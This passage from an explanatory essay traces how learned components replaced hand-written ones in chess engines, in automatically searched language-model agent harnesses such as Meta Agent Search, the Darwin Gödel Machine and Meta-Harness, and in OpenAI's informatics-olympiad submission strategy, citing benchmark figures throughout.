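A capture takes one more subtraction. Recomputing the sum from scratch would mean adding up to 30 columns, and multiplying by the whole table of weights would involve all 41,024. When a king moves, all the inputs for that king change, so the program has to rebuild the sum for that king. Three much smaller layers turn the result into a score.

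This works well with alpha-beta search because neighbouring positions in the tree differ by a single move, so the old sum is nearly always available. According to cp4space, the network still halved Stockfish's speed, from about 100 million positions per second to 50 million, but its better evaluations more than made up for the lost speed. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 fast test games in which the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points. The developers added the network to the main program on 6 August 2020.

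The network was first trained to predict the scores Stockfish produced when it searched millions of positions deeply with its old hand-written evaluation. It therefore reflected human chess knowledge, but it improved on the hand-written function because its training targets included the results of a search. From version 14, the Stockfish team also used data from Leela, whose evaluation was learned from self-play.

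### Deleting the hand-written evaluation

At first Stockfish used both evaluations. The network scored positions where the two sides had roughly equal material, and the faster hand-written function scored the lopsided ones, as *Stockfish NNUE* describes. The developers stopped improving the old code but kept it, hoping it would provide ideas for the network's inputs or for the search.

Stockfish's developers deleted its hand-written evaluation function in July 2023, and NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their explanation. The function made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code and by then added only about two Elo points. In one test of 100,000 games, removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by 2.35 points, with a margin of error of 1.1. The developers accepted the loss so that they would have less code to maintain. On its own, the old function was about 250 points weaker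 than the neural network, according to the Stockfish wiki, as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

| Stockfish version | Evaluation | Reported gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 2020 | Hand-written | 150 over the version that lost to AlphaZero |
| 12, September 2020 | Network, with hand-written function for lopsided positions | About 130 over version 11 |
| 16.1, February 2024 | Two networks, the smaller one for easily decided positions | Up to 27 over version 16 |
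| 18, 2026 | Network with added inputs for threatened pieces | Up to 46 over version 17 |
| 19, 2026 | One network, with added inputs for pairs of pawns | Up to 44 over version 18 |

Some of the gains came from improvements to the search rather than the networks. In version 16.1, the smaller network replaced the last use of the hand-written function. Version 19 dropped that network because it had played some positions badly.

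### Playing without search

If a network can learn to predict the result of a deep search, an engine might not need to search at all. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). Stockfish 16 scored every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion examples. The scoring would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. A transformer with 270 million weights then learned to predict the chance of winning after each move. To play, the program computes this prediction for every legal move and picks the move with the highest chance.

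Ruoss and colleagues then ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs. For AlphaZero and Leela, the middle column gives the rating when the program scores the position after each legal move and searches no deeper.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's transformer | 2299 | |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | 2418 | 2858 |
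| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds for each legal move | | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | | 2935 |

The transformer was 412 Elo points weaker than the version of Stockfish that had produced its training data. It was 636 Elo points weaker than the stronger version, and would be expected to score about 2.5 points in 100 games against it. Search added well over 400 Elo points to both AlphaZero and Leela with their networks unchanged. Larger transformers did better, but going from 136 million to 270 million weights added only 40 Elo points, and Ruoss and colleagues couldn't tell whether further scaling would close the gap.

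Their network also reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there. People often resign lost positions, while programs play on and take advantage of mistakes. In completely winning positions, the network sometimes switched between ways to win without finishing the game. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the network's five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, so the program still used some search.

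Leela's developers have since built stronger transformers by adapting the architecture to chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of them, BT4, plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone. The direct test of this claim was modest, since BT4 won five games against one person rated above 2100 and the grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500.

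### What people still build in 2026

The top chess engines still use search. On 19 April 2026, the Computer Chess Rating Lists rated Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). That lead corresponds to an expected score of about 77% for Stockfish, though the lead depends partly on the hardware, because Leela's large networks need a graphics card.

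Leela's search is a general, hand-written algorithm that contains little chess knowledge. Stockfish's alpha-beta search contains far more, and its developers keep refining the rules for which moves to skip or examine more deeply. Version 18 improved a rule that corrects the network's scores during a game, using errors the search has found in other positions. Developers test such changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays thousands of games between the old and new versions. At one point in 2019, a contributor's data centre brought it to 25,600 games a minute. Stockfish's developers think of the changes themselves, as Dalal and Triggs did for HOG, but they can detect improvements far too small to show up in tests on a few thousand photographs.

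People also choose the inputs to Stockfish's network. Threatened pieces and pawn structure, which the old evaluation scored with hand-written terms, returned as inputs in versions 18 and 19, but training now determines how much they matter and how they combine. The Stockfish team trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a Leela network.

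## Agent programs found by automatic search

Stockfish uses a learned evaluation inside a hand-written search. Since 2022, programmers have used language models in a similar way, writing programs by hand to control what the model is asked, how often, and what happens to its answers. From 2024, researchers tried to automate the writing of these programs too, by having a language model write many of them and keeping the ones that scored best.

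### Patterns that people designed, 2022 to 2024

In the simplest pattern, chain of thought, the model is instructed to write out its reasoning before it answers. A language model produces text piece by piece, so the written steps become part of the input for the final answer. Self-consistency, a variant, generates several chains of thought and takes the most common answer. In self-refinement, the model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. In a debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers, and revise their own.

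A reason-and-act loop, or ReAct, also gives the model tools. If asked which of two rivers is longer, the model might write that it needs the length of the first and request a search. The program runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model decides what to do next. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches a step limit.

None of these patterns works best on every task. Hu and colleagues tested several with GPT-3.5. On MGSM, a set of mathematics questions in several languages, debate scored 39.0%, compared with 28.0% for chain of thought and 27.5% for self-refinement. On the reading comprehension benchmark DROP, chain of thought scored 64.2, compared with 60.6 for debate and 59.2 for self-refinement. Agent builders therefore had to test and tune the patterns for each task, much as Dalal had needed different HOG settings for cats and cars.

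### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues described the automatic design of agents as a search with the same three parts as architecture search: a search space, an algorithm that explores it and an evaluation function that scores each candidate. Most earlier methods had changed only the wording of prompts. Hu and colleagues searched over Python code, which can in principle express any agent, so they didn't have to list the permitted operations, unlike the designers of NASNet's cells. They did write a framework of under 100 lines with basic functions, such as sending a question to a model, so that the search only had to produce one function that takes a task and returns an answer.

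Their search algorithm, Meta Agent Search, uses a language model as a "meta agent" that designs other agents:

1. The program fills an archive with hand-designed agents, such as chain of thought and debate, and their scores.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code. It then reviews the design twice to check that it is new.
3. The program runs the new agent on validation questions. If the code fails, the meta agent tries to repair it, up to five times.
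4. The program adds the agent and its score to the archive and returns to step 2.

The instructions call for interesting designs as well as high scores, because an idea from a weak agent may be useful in a later one.

Hu and colleagues first tried this on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. They used 20 easy puzzles for validation and 60 for testing, all with grids of at most 5 by 5 squares. GPT-4 designed agents for 25 iterations, and the agents ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. In the third iteration, GPT-4 wrote an agent that produces several answers by chain of thought, refines them and combines the best. Many later designs reused this idea. The best agent added an elaborate feedback step that combined ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12.

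This agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, compared with 8.0% for self-consistency, the best hand-designed pattern. That gap is weak evidence by itself, because each figure has a margin of error of three to four points and the researchers picked their top agents by accuracy on the test puzzles, which favours agents that were lucky there. But they also ran the top three agents with other models, where luck in GPT-3.5's answers could not help. The best of the three, which was not the one that did best with GPT-3.5, solved 37.0% with GPT-4 and 48.3% with Claude Sonnet, compared with 23.0% and 39.3% for the best hand-designed pattern. The stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement.

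Hu and colleagues then ran separate searches of 30 iterations on four other benchmarks and scored the resulting agents on held-out tasks, which were used only for the final test. The table compares these agents with the best hand-designed pattern and with a method that optimises only the prompt.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed pattern | Prompt optimisation | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
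| DROP, reading comprehension | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| MGSM, mathematics | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| MMLU, questions from many subjects | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains of 13.6 points on DROP and 14.4 on MGSM are far outside the margin of error, but the gains on MMLU and GPQA are not. Hu and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for many of the science questions. A better program around a model can catch arithmetic errors but can't supply facts the model never learned.

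The agents found on MGSM also worked on other mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, the best one scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed pattern. On GSM-Hard, the scores were 31.2% and 18.0% respectively. The agents also beat the hand-designed patterns on DROP by up to 6 points, but not clearly on MMLU.

### Whether the archive helped

Hu and colleagues credited much of this success to the archive, which let the meta agent build on its earlier designs. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this on the same four benchmarks with three versions of the search. In the first, the meta agent read all earlier designs, as in the original search. In the second, it read only the seven hand-designed agents that started the archive, so each new design was an independent attempt. In the third, it read the seven best agents so far.

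The best hand-designed agent averaged 49.0 on the test questions. The search raised this to 52.2 when the meta agent read all earlier designs, 55.9 when it read only the starting agents, and 55.2 when it read the seven best. The search beat hand design, but the meta agent did better without its own earlier designs than with all of them. Most of the difference came from MGSM, where scores varied by several points between the three runs, so the order of the last two versions means little. Something similar happened earlier in architecture search, where random search matched more elaborate methods.

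The new agents also cost more to run. Suppose a hand-designed agent costs 1 cent per question and gets half of them right, or 2 cents per correct answer. An automatically designed agent that costs 1.3 cents per question must get more than 65% right to be cheaper per correct answer, and the savings must also cover the cost of the search. El and colleagues found that they did so only on DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions. On the other benchmarks, they never did. This calculation suits tasks where a correct answer has a fixed value. A business that loses a lot of money on each wrong answer would reach a different conclusion.

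### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Meta Agent Search improves the agents it designs, but the meta agent stays the same throughout. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a programming agent that edits its own code, so the designer can improve too. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change on programming benchmarks instead. They assumed that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code.

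The program starts with a single agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Every agent keeps some chance of selection, so the program can return to an old design if newer ones stop improving. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The program tests the new version on ten tasks, and then on more if it does well. Any version that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores lower than the agent it was copied from.

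After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent could view selected lines instead of whole files and replace specific pieces of text. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one, which resembles self-consistency. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

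Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the program kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, and one bad change made later improvements harder. Both did worse than the full version on both benchmarks.

These scores are somewhat inflated because the search used benchmark results to choose between agents. Polyglot scores rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but by 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The transfer tests are more convincing. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the one developed there. The agent developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points more than the original agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the underlying model, the agent developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the original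 agent solved 19.0%.

The best agents matched the leading open-source agent on SWE-bench and clearly beat Aider, which developers had tested against Polyglot for over a year, but they were still behind the best proprietary agents. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. People had set the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agent couldn't change them. Later systems changed this part of the design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure that covers all of an agent's descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can edit its own procedure for making changes.

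### Meta-Harness

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, removed most of the rules from the search itself. They used an existing programming agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, as the "proposer" that writes new harnesses, and let it decide which earlier attempts to study. The search works like this:

1. The program tests a few existing harnesses on a set of search tasks. For each one, it saves a folder with the code, the scores and the full execution traces, which record every prompt, tool call and answer.
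2. The proposer looks through the folders with ordinary commands for searching and reading files. In the most demanding experiment, it typically opened 82 files per round.
3. It works out why earlier harnesses failed and writes new ones, each a single Python file.
4. The program checks that the new harnesses run, tests them, and saves their folders alongside the others.
5. After about 20 rounds and 60 harnesses, the program picks out those that no other harness beats on both accuracy and the amount of text the model must read. Only these go on to the held-out tasks.

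A run takes a few hours. Lee and colleagues think the method only became practical around early 2026, when programming agents had improved enough.

The first experiment tested how well harnesses helped the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B classify texts after seeing labelled examples. The three datasets were LawBench (criminal charges that fit a case), Symptom2Disease (diseases that fit a patient's description) and USPTO (chemicals needed to make a given molecule). The best harness averaged 48.6% on the test questions and used less than a quarter as much extra text as ACE, the best hand-designed rival, which averaged 40.9%.

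ACE was a weak baseline, though, since simply showing the model all the labelled examples scored 40.8%. The gain was also uneven, with the new harness scoring 16 points higher than ACE on LawBench and 9 higher on Symptom2Disease, but 2 lower on USPTO.

The researchers also varied what the proposer could read. The table shows accuracy on the search tasks.

| What the proposer may read | Median harness, % | Best harness, % |
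|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and summaries of the traces | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

The median harness written with full traces was better than the best one written without them. Summaries of the traces didn't help, probably because whoever writes a summary must guess in advance which details will matter. A score shows that a harness got a case wrong, but only the trace can show why, such as the relevant example never reaching the model.

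This comparison also counters part of the criticism by El and colleagues. In the same experiment, the best harness written without learning from earlier ones scored 44.2%. That was slightly better than the 43.3% of OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search, but well short of Meta-Harness. Earlier attempts seem to be useful to a designer that can inspect them in detail. The methods had the same number of test runs, but Meta-Harness had more information to read.

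In the second experiment, the harness searched over 500,000 solved problems for examples that might help with olympiad-level mathematics. It raised the average score of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%, although the automatic search that found the harness had used only one of them. An ordinary keyword search reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from looking up examples rather than from how the harness chose them.

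The third experiment used TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. With Opus 4.6, the new harness solved 76.4% of them, while Terminus-KIRA, a hand-designed harness that the search started from, solved 74.7%, a difference of between one and two tasks. Another hand-designed agent, ForgeCode, had 81.8% on the public leaderboard, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its published code. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, their harness came first with 37.6%, and the next best solved 35.5%. They searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, though they checked the harness for text copied from particular tasks.

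### Comparison with trying again

A search of this kind runs the same tasks many times, so part of its apparent gain may come from the extra attempts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave several methods five attempts each per task on a corrected version of the terminal benchmark and averaged the results over three models.

In one setting, the agent could not check its work and had to submit one answer. In the other, it could run the benchmark's own tests after each attempt, and the table gives the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts.

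| Use of the budget | One answer, no tests, % | Solved within five attempts, with tests, % |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the initial harness | 68.2 | – |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Improving one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Improving a separate harness for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Improving a shared harness was the worst use of the budget in both settings. Without tests, it did slightly worse than a single attempt because the agent had to judge its own failures.

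People can reuse a harness on new tasks where they have no tests, an advantage this table doesn't show. Wang and colleagues therefore also improved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose the best with 10 others, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after.

This result casts serious doubt on claims based on searching and scoring with the same tasks, but it doesn't rule out harness search in general. Wang and colleagues tested Agentic Harness Engineering rather than Meta-Harness, and switched off the part that looks for ideas outside the benchmark. They also ran only five rounds, and 34 tasks are too few to detect a gain of a few points. They suggested that a simple harness may already be enough for most terminal tasks that current models can solve.

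### Solving tasks more often or solving more tasks

An average success rate can rise in two quite different ways. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, use "elicitation" for succeeding more often on tasks that the agent could already solve now and then, and "expansion" for solving tasks it could not solve before. To separate them, they use pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

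1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a new harness raises the success rate on one task from 0.2 to 0.9 but lowers it on another from 0.05 to 0. The average success rate rises from 0.125 to 0.45. With 64 attempts per task, the old harness almost certainly solves the first task at least once and solves the second with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96, so its expected pass@64 is about 0.98. The new harness almost certainly solves the first task but can't solve the second, so its expected pass@64 is about 0.5.

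| Attempts per task | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.495 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.981 | 0.500 |

The old harness overtakes the new one when each gets six attempts. Which is better depends on how many attempts the user can run and whether the user can tell which one succeeded. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent 64 times and keep the version that passes, but a patient given 64 different diagnoses has no such way to find the right one.

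Kim and colleagues ran Meta-Harness on the same three classification datasets, with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer and GPT-OSS-20B as the model that answers. For comparison, they ran the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with the basic harness, which shows labelled examples to the model.

| Dataset | Attempts | 20B, basic harness, % | 20B, optimised harness, % | 120B, basic harness, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
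| Symptom2Disease | 1 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Symptom2Disease | 64 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| LawBench | 1 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| LawBench | 64 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| USPTO | 1 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| USPTO | 64 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

On LawBench, the small model with the optimised harness started 16 points ahead of the large model but fell behind by the eleventh attempt. The optimised harness improved the small model's score by 25 points over the basic harness. This gain was mostly elicitation, since 21 of the points came from cases that the small model also solved at least once in 64 attempts with the basic harness. The optimised harness solved seven cases that the basic harness did not, but failed on four that the basic harness solved.

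The Symptom2Disease figures for 64 attempts are weak evidence. There are only 22 diseases, so a program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 64 attempts about 95% of the time. More generally, a harness can score well over many attempts just by varying its answers. The basic harness had an advantage here because it showed the model a new random selection of examples each time. LawBench and USPTO are better evidence because their answers are harder to guess.

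The harness also did badly on three new classification datasets, scoring 3 to 10 points below the basic harness on each when given four attempts. Kim and colleagues found one reason in the code. When a dataset had at least 30 short labels, the harness chose a prompt that allows several labels per answer. That suits LawBench, where a defendant may face several charges, but Banking77, a set of customers' questions to a bank, requires exactly one. The model gave two labels for "I need a new card and I live in the United States", so its answer was wrong. The harness that Lee and colleagues found averaged 2.9 points higher than ACE on nine new datasets, but it too scored lower on Banking77 than showing the model 32 examples.

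### Hard tasks

An agent that can act on its surroundings has more room for expansion. In HotpotQA, the answer to a question is spread over several Wikipedia articles. For a question about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the basic harness repeated the question in its second search and never found the article on Litto in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for what it had just learned, found the article 125 times, and answered correctly 122 times.

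Gains like this did not give a clear advantage on the hardest questions. Kim and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B in optimised harnesses with the same model in the basic harness and with the larger Qwen3-32B. Over all questions, the small model with either of two optimised harnesses did better than the large model on a single attempt. On questions the benchmark labels hard, neither harness beat the large model at any number of attempts. With 128 attempts, the small model solved 71 to 73% of the hard questions with the optimised harnesses and 71% with the basic one, while the large model solved 78%. These percentages would fit a set of 41 hard questions, in which case the gap between the large model and the better harness would be only two questions. But all 40 harnesses from one search scored below the large model on these questions.

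Repeating the search with more hard questions raised the success rate on a single attempt from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the large model, but the share solved within 128 attempts stayed at 73%. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, the optimised harnesses did solve more of the hard tasks within 128 attempts, 89 to 92% compared with 83% for the basic harness. At best, this equalled what the same model achieved by reasoning for longer.

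*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found, on longer tasks, that the harness affected reliability more than the best result. The study gave seven models 36 research and engineering problems, each lasting 2 to 12 hours. Two of the models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code, varied less between runs with their makers' own harnesses than with a shared one, but their best scores barely changed.

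### Optimised harnesses for smaller models

Smaller models have often gained the most from harness search. On LawBench, an optimised harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt success rate by 25 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 11. On HotpotQA, GPT-OSS-20B with an optimised harness solved 89.0% of questions within 128 attempts, compared with 85.3% for the 120B model with the basic harness. This is useful because a company can run the search once with an expensive model as the proposer, then use the resulting harness many times with a cheap model.

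Automatic search does not help every model. Wang and colleagues found no gain on held-out terminal tasks for GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model they tested, whose score fell by 1.4 points. A harness can organise what a small model does, but some steps may still be too hard for the model.

It is also unclear whether each model needs its own harness. *Self-Harness* (2026) argues that good harnesses are specific to a model, because models fail in different ways. In its system, an agent collects its own failures, proposes small changes to its harness, and keeps them only if tests show that nothing else has broken. But the mathematics harness from Meta-Harness helped four models that the search had never used, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent improved more with a newer model than with its own. A harness can evidently contain both general improvements, such as better editing tools, and corrections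 for one model's habits.

### Unfamiliar games

Wang and colleagues thought that harness search might be more useful on tasks where agents still have much room to improve and receive detailed feedback. They tried ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games whose rules the player must discover. Players earn credit only for completed levels, and less of it if they needed more moves than people did. The maximum score is 100.

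An agent based on VISTA, a strong hand-designed harness, played the 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and scored 43.3. When the agent could rewrite its memory, tools and instructions during play, it scored 77.5. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools for themselves, such as one that compares two successive screens. The agent adapted its harness to each game separately, so the scores don't show whether the changes would help in a different game.

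Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested whether language models can write and improve their own harnesses. They gave each model a nearly empty folder, documentation and a general programming tool, and asked it to write a complete harness for playing games. The harness played five development games, and the model then revised it using the code, the scores, the costs and a record of play. Each model went through this cycle twice without human help. Each version of the harness also played 20 held-out games, whose results the model never saw.

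The experiment covered nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three runs of each. This gave 27 series of three versions, and with 25 games per version there were 2,025 evaluations.

| Games | First version | Gain after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 development games | 26.1 | 8.4 |
| 20 held-out games | 24.5 | 2.8 |

The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the average effect could be slightly harmful or fairly useful. The study could reliably detect only gains of about 6.5 points or more. Its clearer result is that the models' revisions helped 5.6 points more on games the models had seen than on held-out games, with an interval from 1.8 to 9.8.

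The average also combines large gains and large losses. Fifteen of the 27 series improved on the held-out games and twelve got worse. In one series, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired its harness's memory and its limits on moves, and the score rose from 29.2 to 53.6. In another, the same model replaced a continuous conversation with separate calls and short notes. This cut the cost per game from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score fell from 44.0 to 22.0. Some of the smaller changes were probably noise, because the scores of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 4 points over ten runs on the held-out games.

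The models could have kept an earlier version whenever a revision did not look worthwhile, but none ever did. The smallest revision added or removed 84 lines of code. When Lehmann and Vahdati picked the version with the best score on the development games, the held-out gain rose to 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.7, and the number of series that got worse fell from twelve to five. They thought of this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it still needs to be tested on new games. But it takes almost no extra work to apply, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive already makes such a choice possible.

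*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, found other weaknesses in the builders. The less successful ones settled early on a minimal design and stopped improving it. Many also failed to track the time and lost all their answers when it ran out in the middle of a run. The successful ones asked for scores less often and spent longer thinking between requests.

Harnesses designed under human direction still get better results with some of the same models. Tycho, a harness that Lehmann helped to build, reaches 100 on every public game with Claude Opus 5. The harnesses that Opus 5 wrote for itself averaged 40 on the 20 held-out games after two revisions. The comparison is not quite fair, because Tycho's developers used all the public games to choose between versions. Tycho also calls the model hundreds of times per game, while Opus 5's own harnesses called it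 14 to 18 times and left most of the play to fixed code.

The strongest model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, scored between 92.6 and 97.6 with harnesses it wrote itself. On the official leaderboard, it scored 99.9 with a harness that does little more than preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

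## Hand-written agent instructions that stronger models no longer need

Harness search replaces a program that people wrote with one that a language model wrote. Developers can also delete a hand-written part of an agent once training has taught the model the behaviour that part supplied. For example, chain of thought took an instruction in the prompt in 2022, but OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, reasons at length without one because reinforcement learning trained it to.

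### A selection strategy for the informatics olympiad

Programming contests are a good place to compare hand-written strategies with trained behaviour, because tests show whether a program is correct. In 2024 OpenAI entered its o1-ioi system in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) under the same conditions as the human contestants. It had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each. Each problem is divided into subtasks, and a contestant's score on a subtask is the best from all their submissions.

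As OpenAI explains in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), its researchers first trained o1 further on programming problems. They then wrote a strategy for deciding which programs to submit:

1. Write a separate problem statement for each subtask, leaving out the other subtasks, and have the model produce 10,000 programs for each one.
2. Have the model write programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. Keep 256 inputs that pass at least 75% of these checks.
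3. Run all the candidate programs on the 256 inputs and group those that give identical outputs.
4. Score each candidate with a trained scoring function, and lower the score for errors on the generated inputs or on the public tests. A group's score is the average of its members' scores, minus a penalty for every program already submitted from that group.
5. Go through the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and submit the best program from the best group. When a subtask is solved, use its outputs to rule out candidates for any harder subtask that includes it.

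The grouping helps because correct programs give the same outputs, while wrong programs tend to fail in different ways. The penalty keeps the system from using all its submissions on one common mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that one group scores 0.80, another scores 0.72, and the penalty is 0.10. If a submission from the first group fails, that group's score drops to 0.70 and the next submission comes from the second. The researchers set the penalties by random search, simulating the submission process on problems from earlier olympiads.

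With this strategy, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile of contestants. Choosing 50 programs at random would have given 156 points on average. OpenAI also simulated contests from CodeForces, a website that rates programmers roughly as Elo ratings rank chess players:

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model | 808 | 11 |
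| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi without a selection strategy | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 | 98 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8 |

The full strategy raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points, but 285 of those came from the simplest rule, rejecting programs that fail the public tests.

OpenAI's next model, o3, had no such strategy. For the olympiad problems, the researchers gave it each original problem statement, produced 1,024 programs, and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. It scored 395.64 points, while a gold medal took about 360. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small random inputs and compared the results. Nobody had written this procedure for it, and the procedure does within one attempt part of what the hand-written strategy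 did by comparing thousands of attempts.

### What OpenAI did not vary

OpenAI changed the model at the same time as it removed the strategy, so the jump from 213 to 395.64 points does not measure the effect of removing the strategy. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computation than o1. The version of o3 that solved the olympiad problems had also seen newer training data than the version tested on CodeForces, though the olympiad took place after that data ended. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have needed to run o3 with the old strategy and o1-ioi with the simple rule it used for o3, but it reported neither test. The results show that a better model without the strategy scored far higher than o1-ioi did with it, but the strategy might also have added points to o3.

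Another OpenAI result helps to explain why the strategy was vulnerable. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection, o1-ioi scored 362.14, just enough for gold. The system was therefore writing good enough programs but failing to select them for submission. Submitting everything scored 206 points more than random selection, and the hand-written strategy recovered only 57 of those points. A model that checks its own work addresses the same weakness, with the advantage that it can compare each program with what the program is supposed to do.

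A small part of o3's strategy still came from the researchers rather than from training, namely the rule of submitting the 50 programs produced with the most computation.

Researchers working with other models returned to elaborate strategies. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, sampled many solutions, grouped them by behaviour, ranked them and submitted them in rotation, much as o1-ioi had. This brought the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) described models that were trained extensively for programming contests and still used a designed procedure, GenCorrect, which generates solutions in repeated rounds. Researchers evidently still find such procedures worth writing when they want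 the best possible result from a given model.

### Training a harness into the weights

The checking habit of o3 was a by-product of training on problems with verifiable answers, but developers can also transfer a harness's behaviour to a model on purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this harness distillation. A harness made for one kind of task guides the model during training, the model learns the behaviour the harness produces, and the developers then discard the harness.

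One way to do this is to train the model on recordings of its own work inside the special harness, but this fails if that harness has tools that the ordinary one lacks. The trained model keeps calling the missing tools until it runs out of turns. On the USPTO chemistry task, accuracy was 12% both before and after this kind of training. The recordings would have to show the useful behaviour done with the tools the model will have later.

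### Autonomous loops and the arithmetic of errors

In spring 2023, programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI gave language models a goal and let them work towards it in a loop, with little supervision. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, explains their failure by the way errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.95 and a task takes 20 steps, the chance that all of them go right is:

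0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

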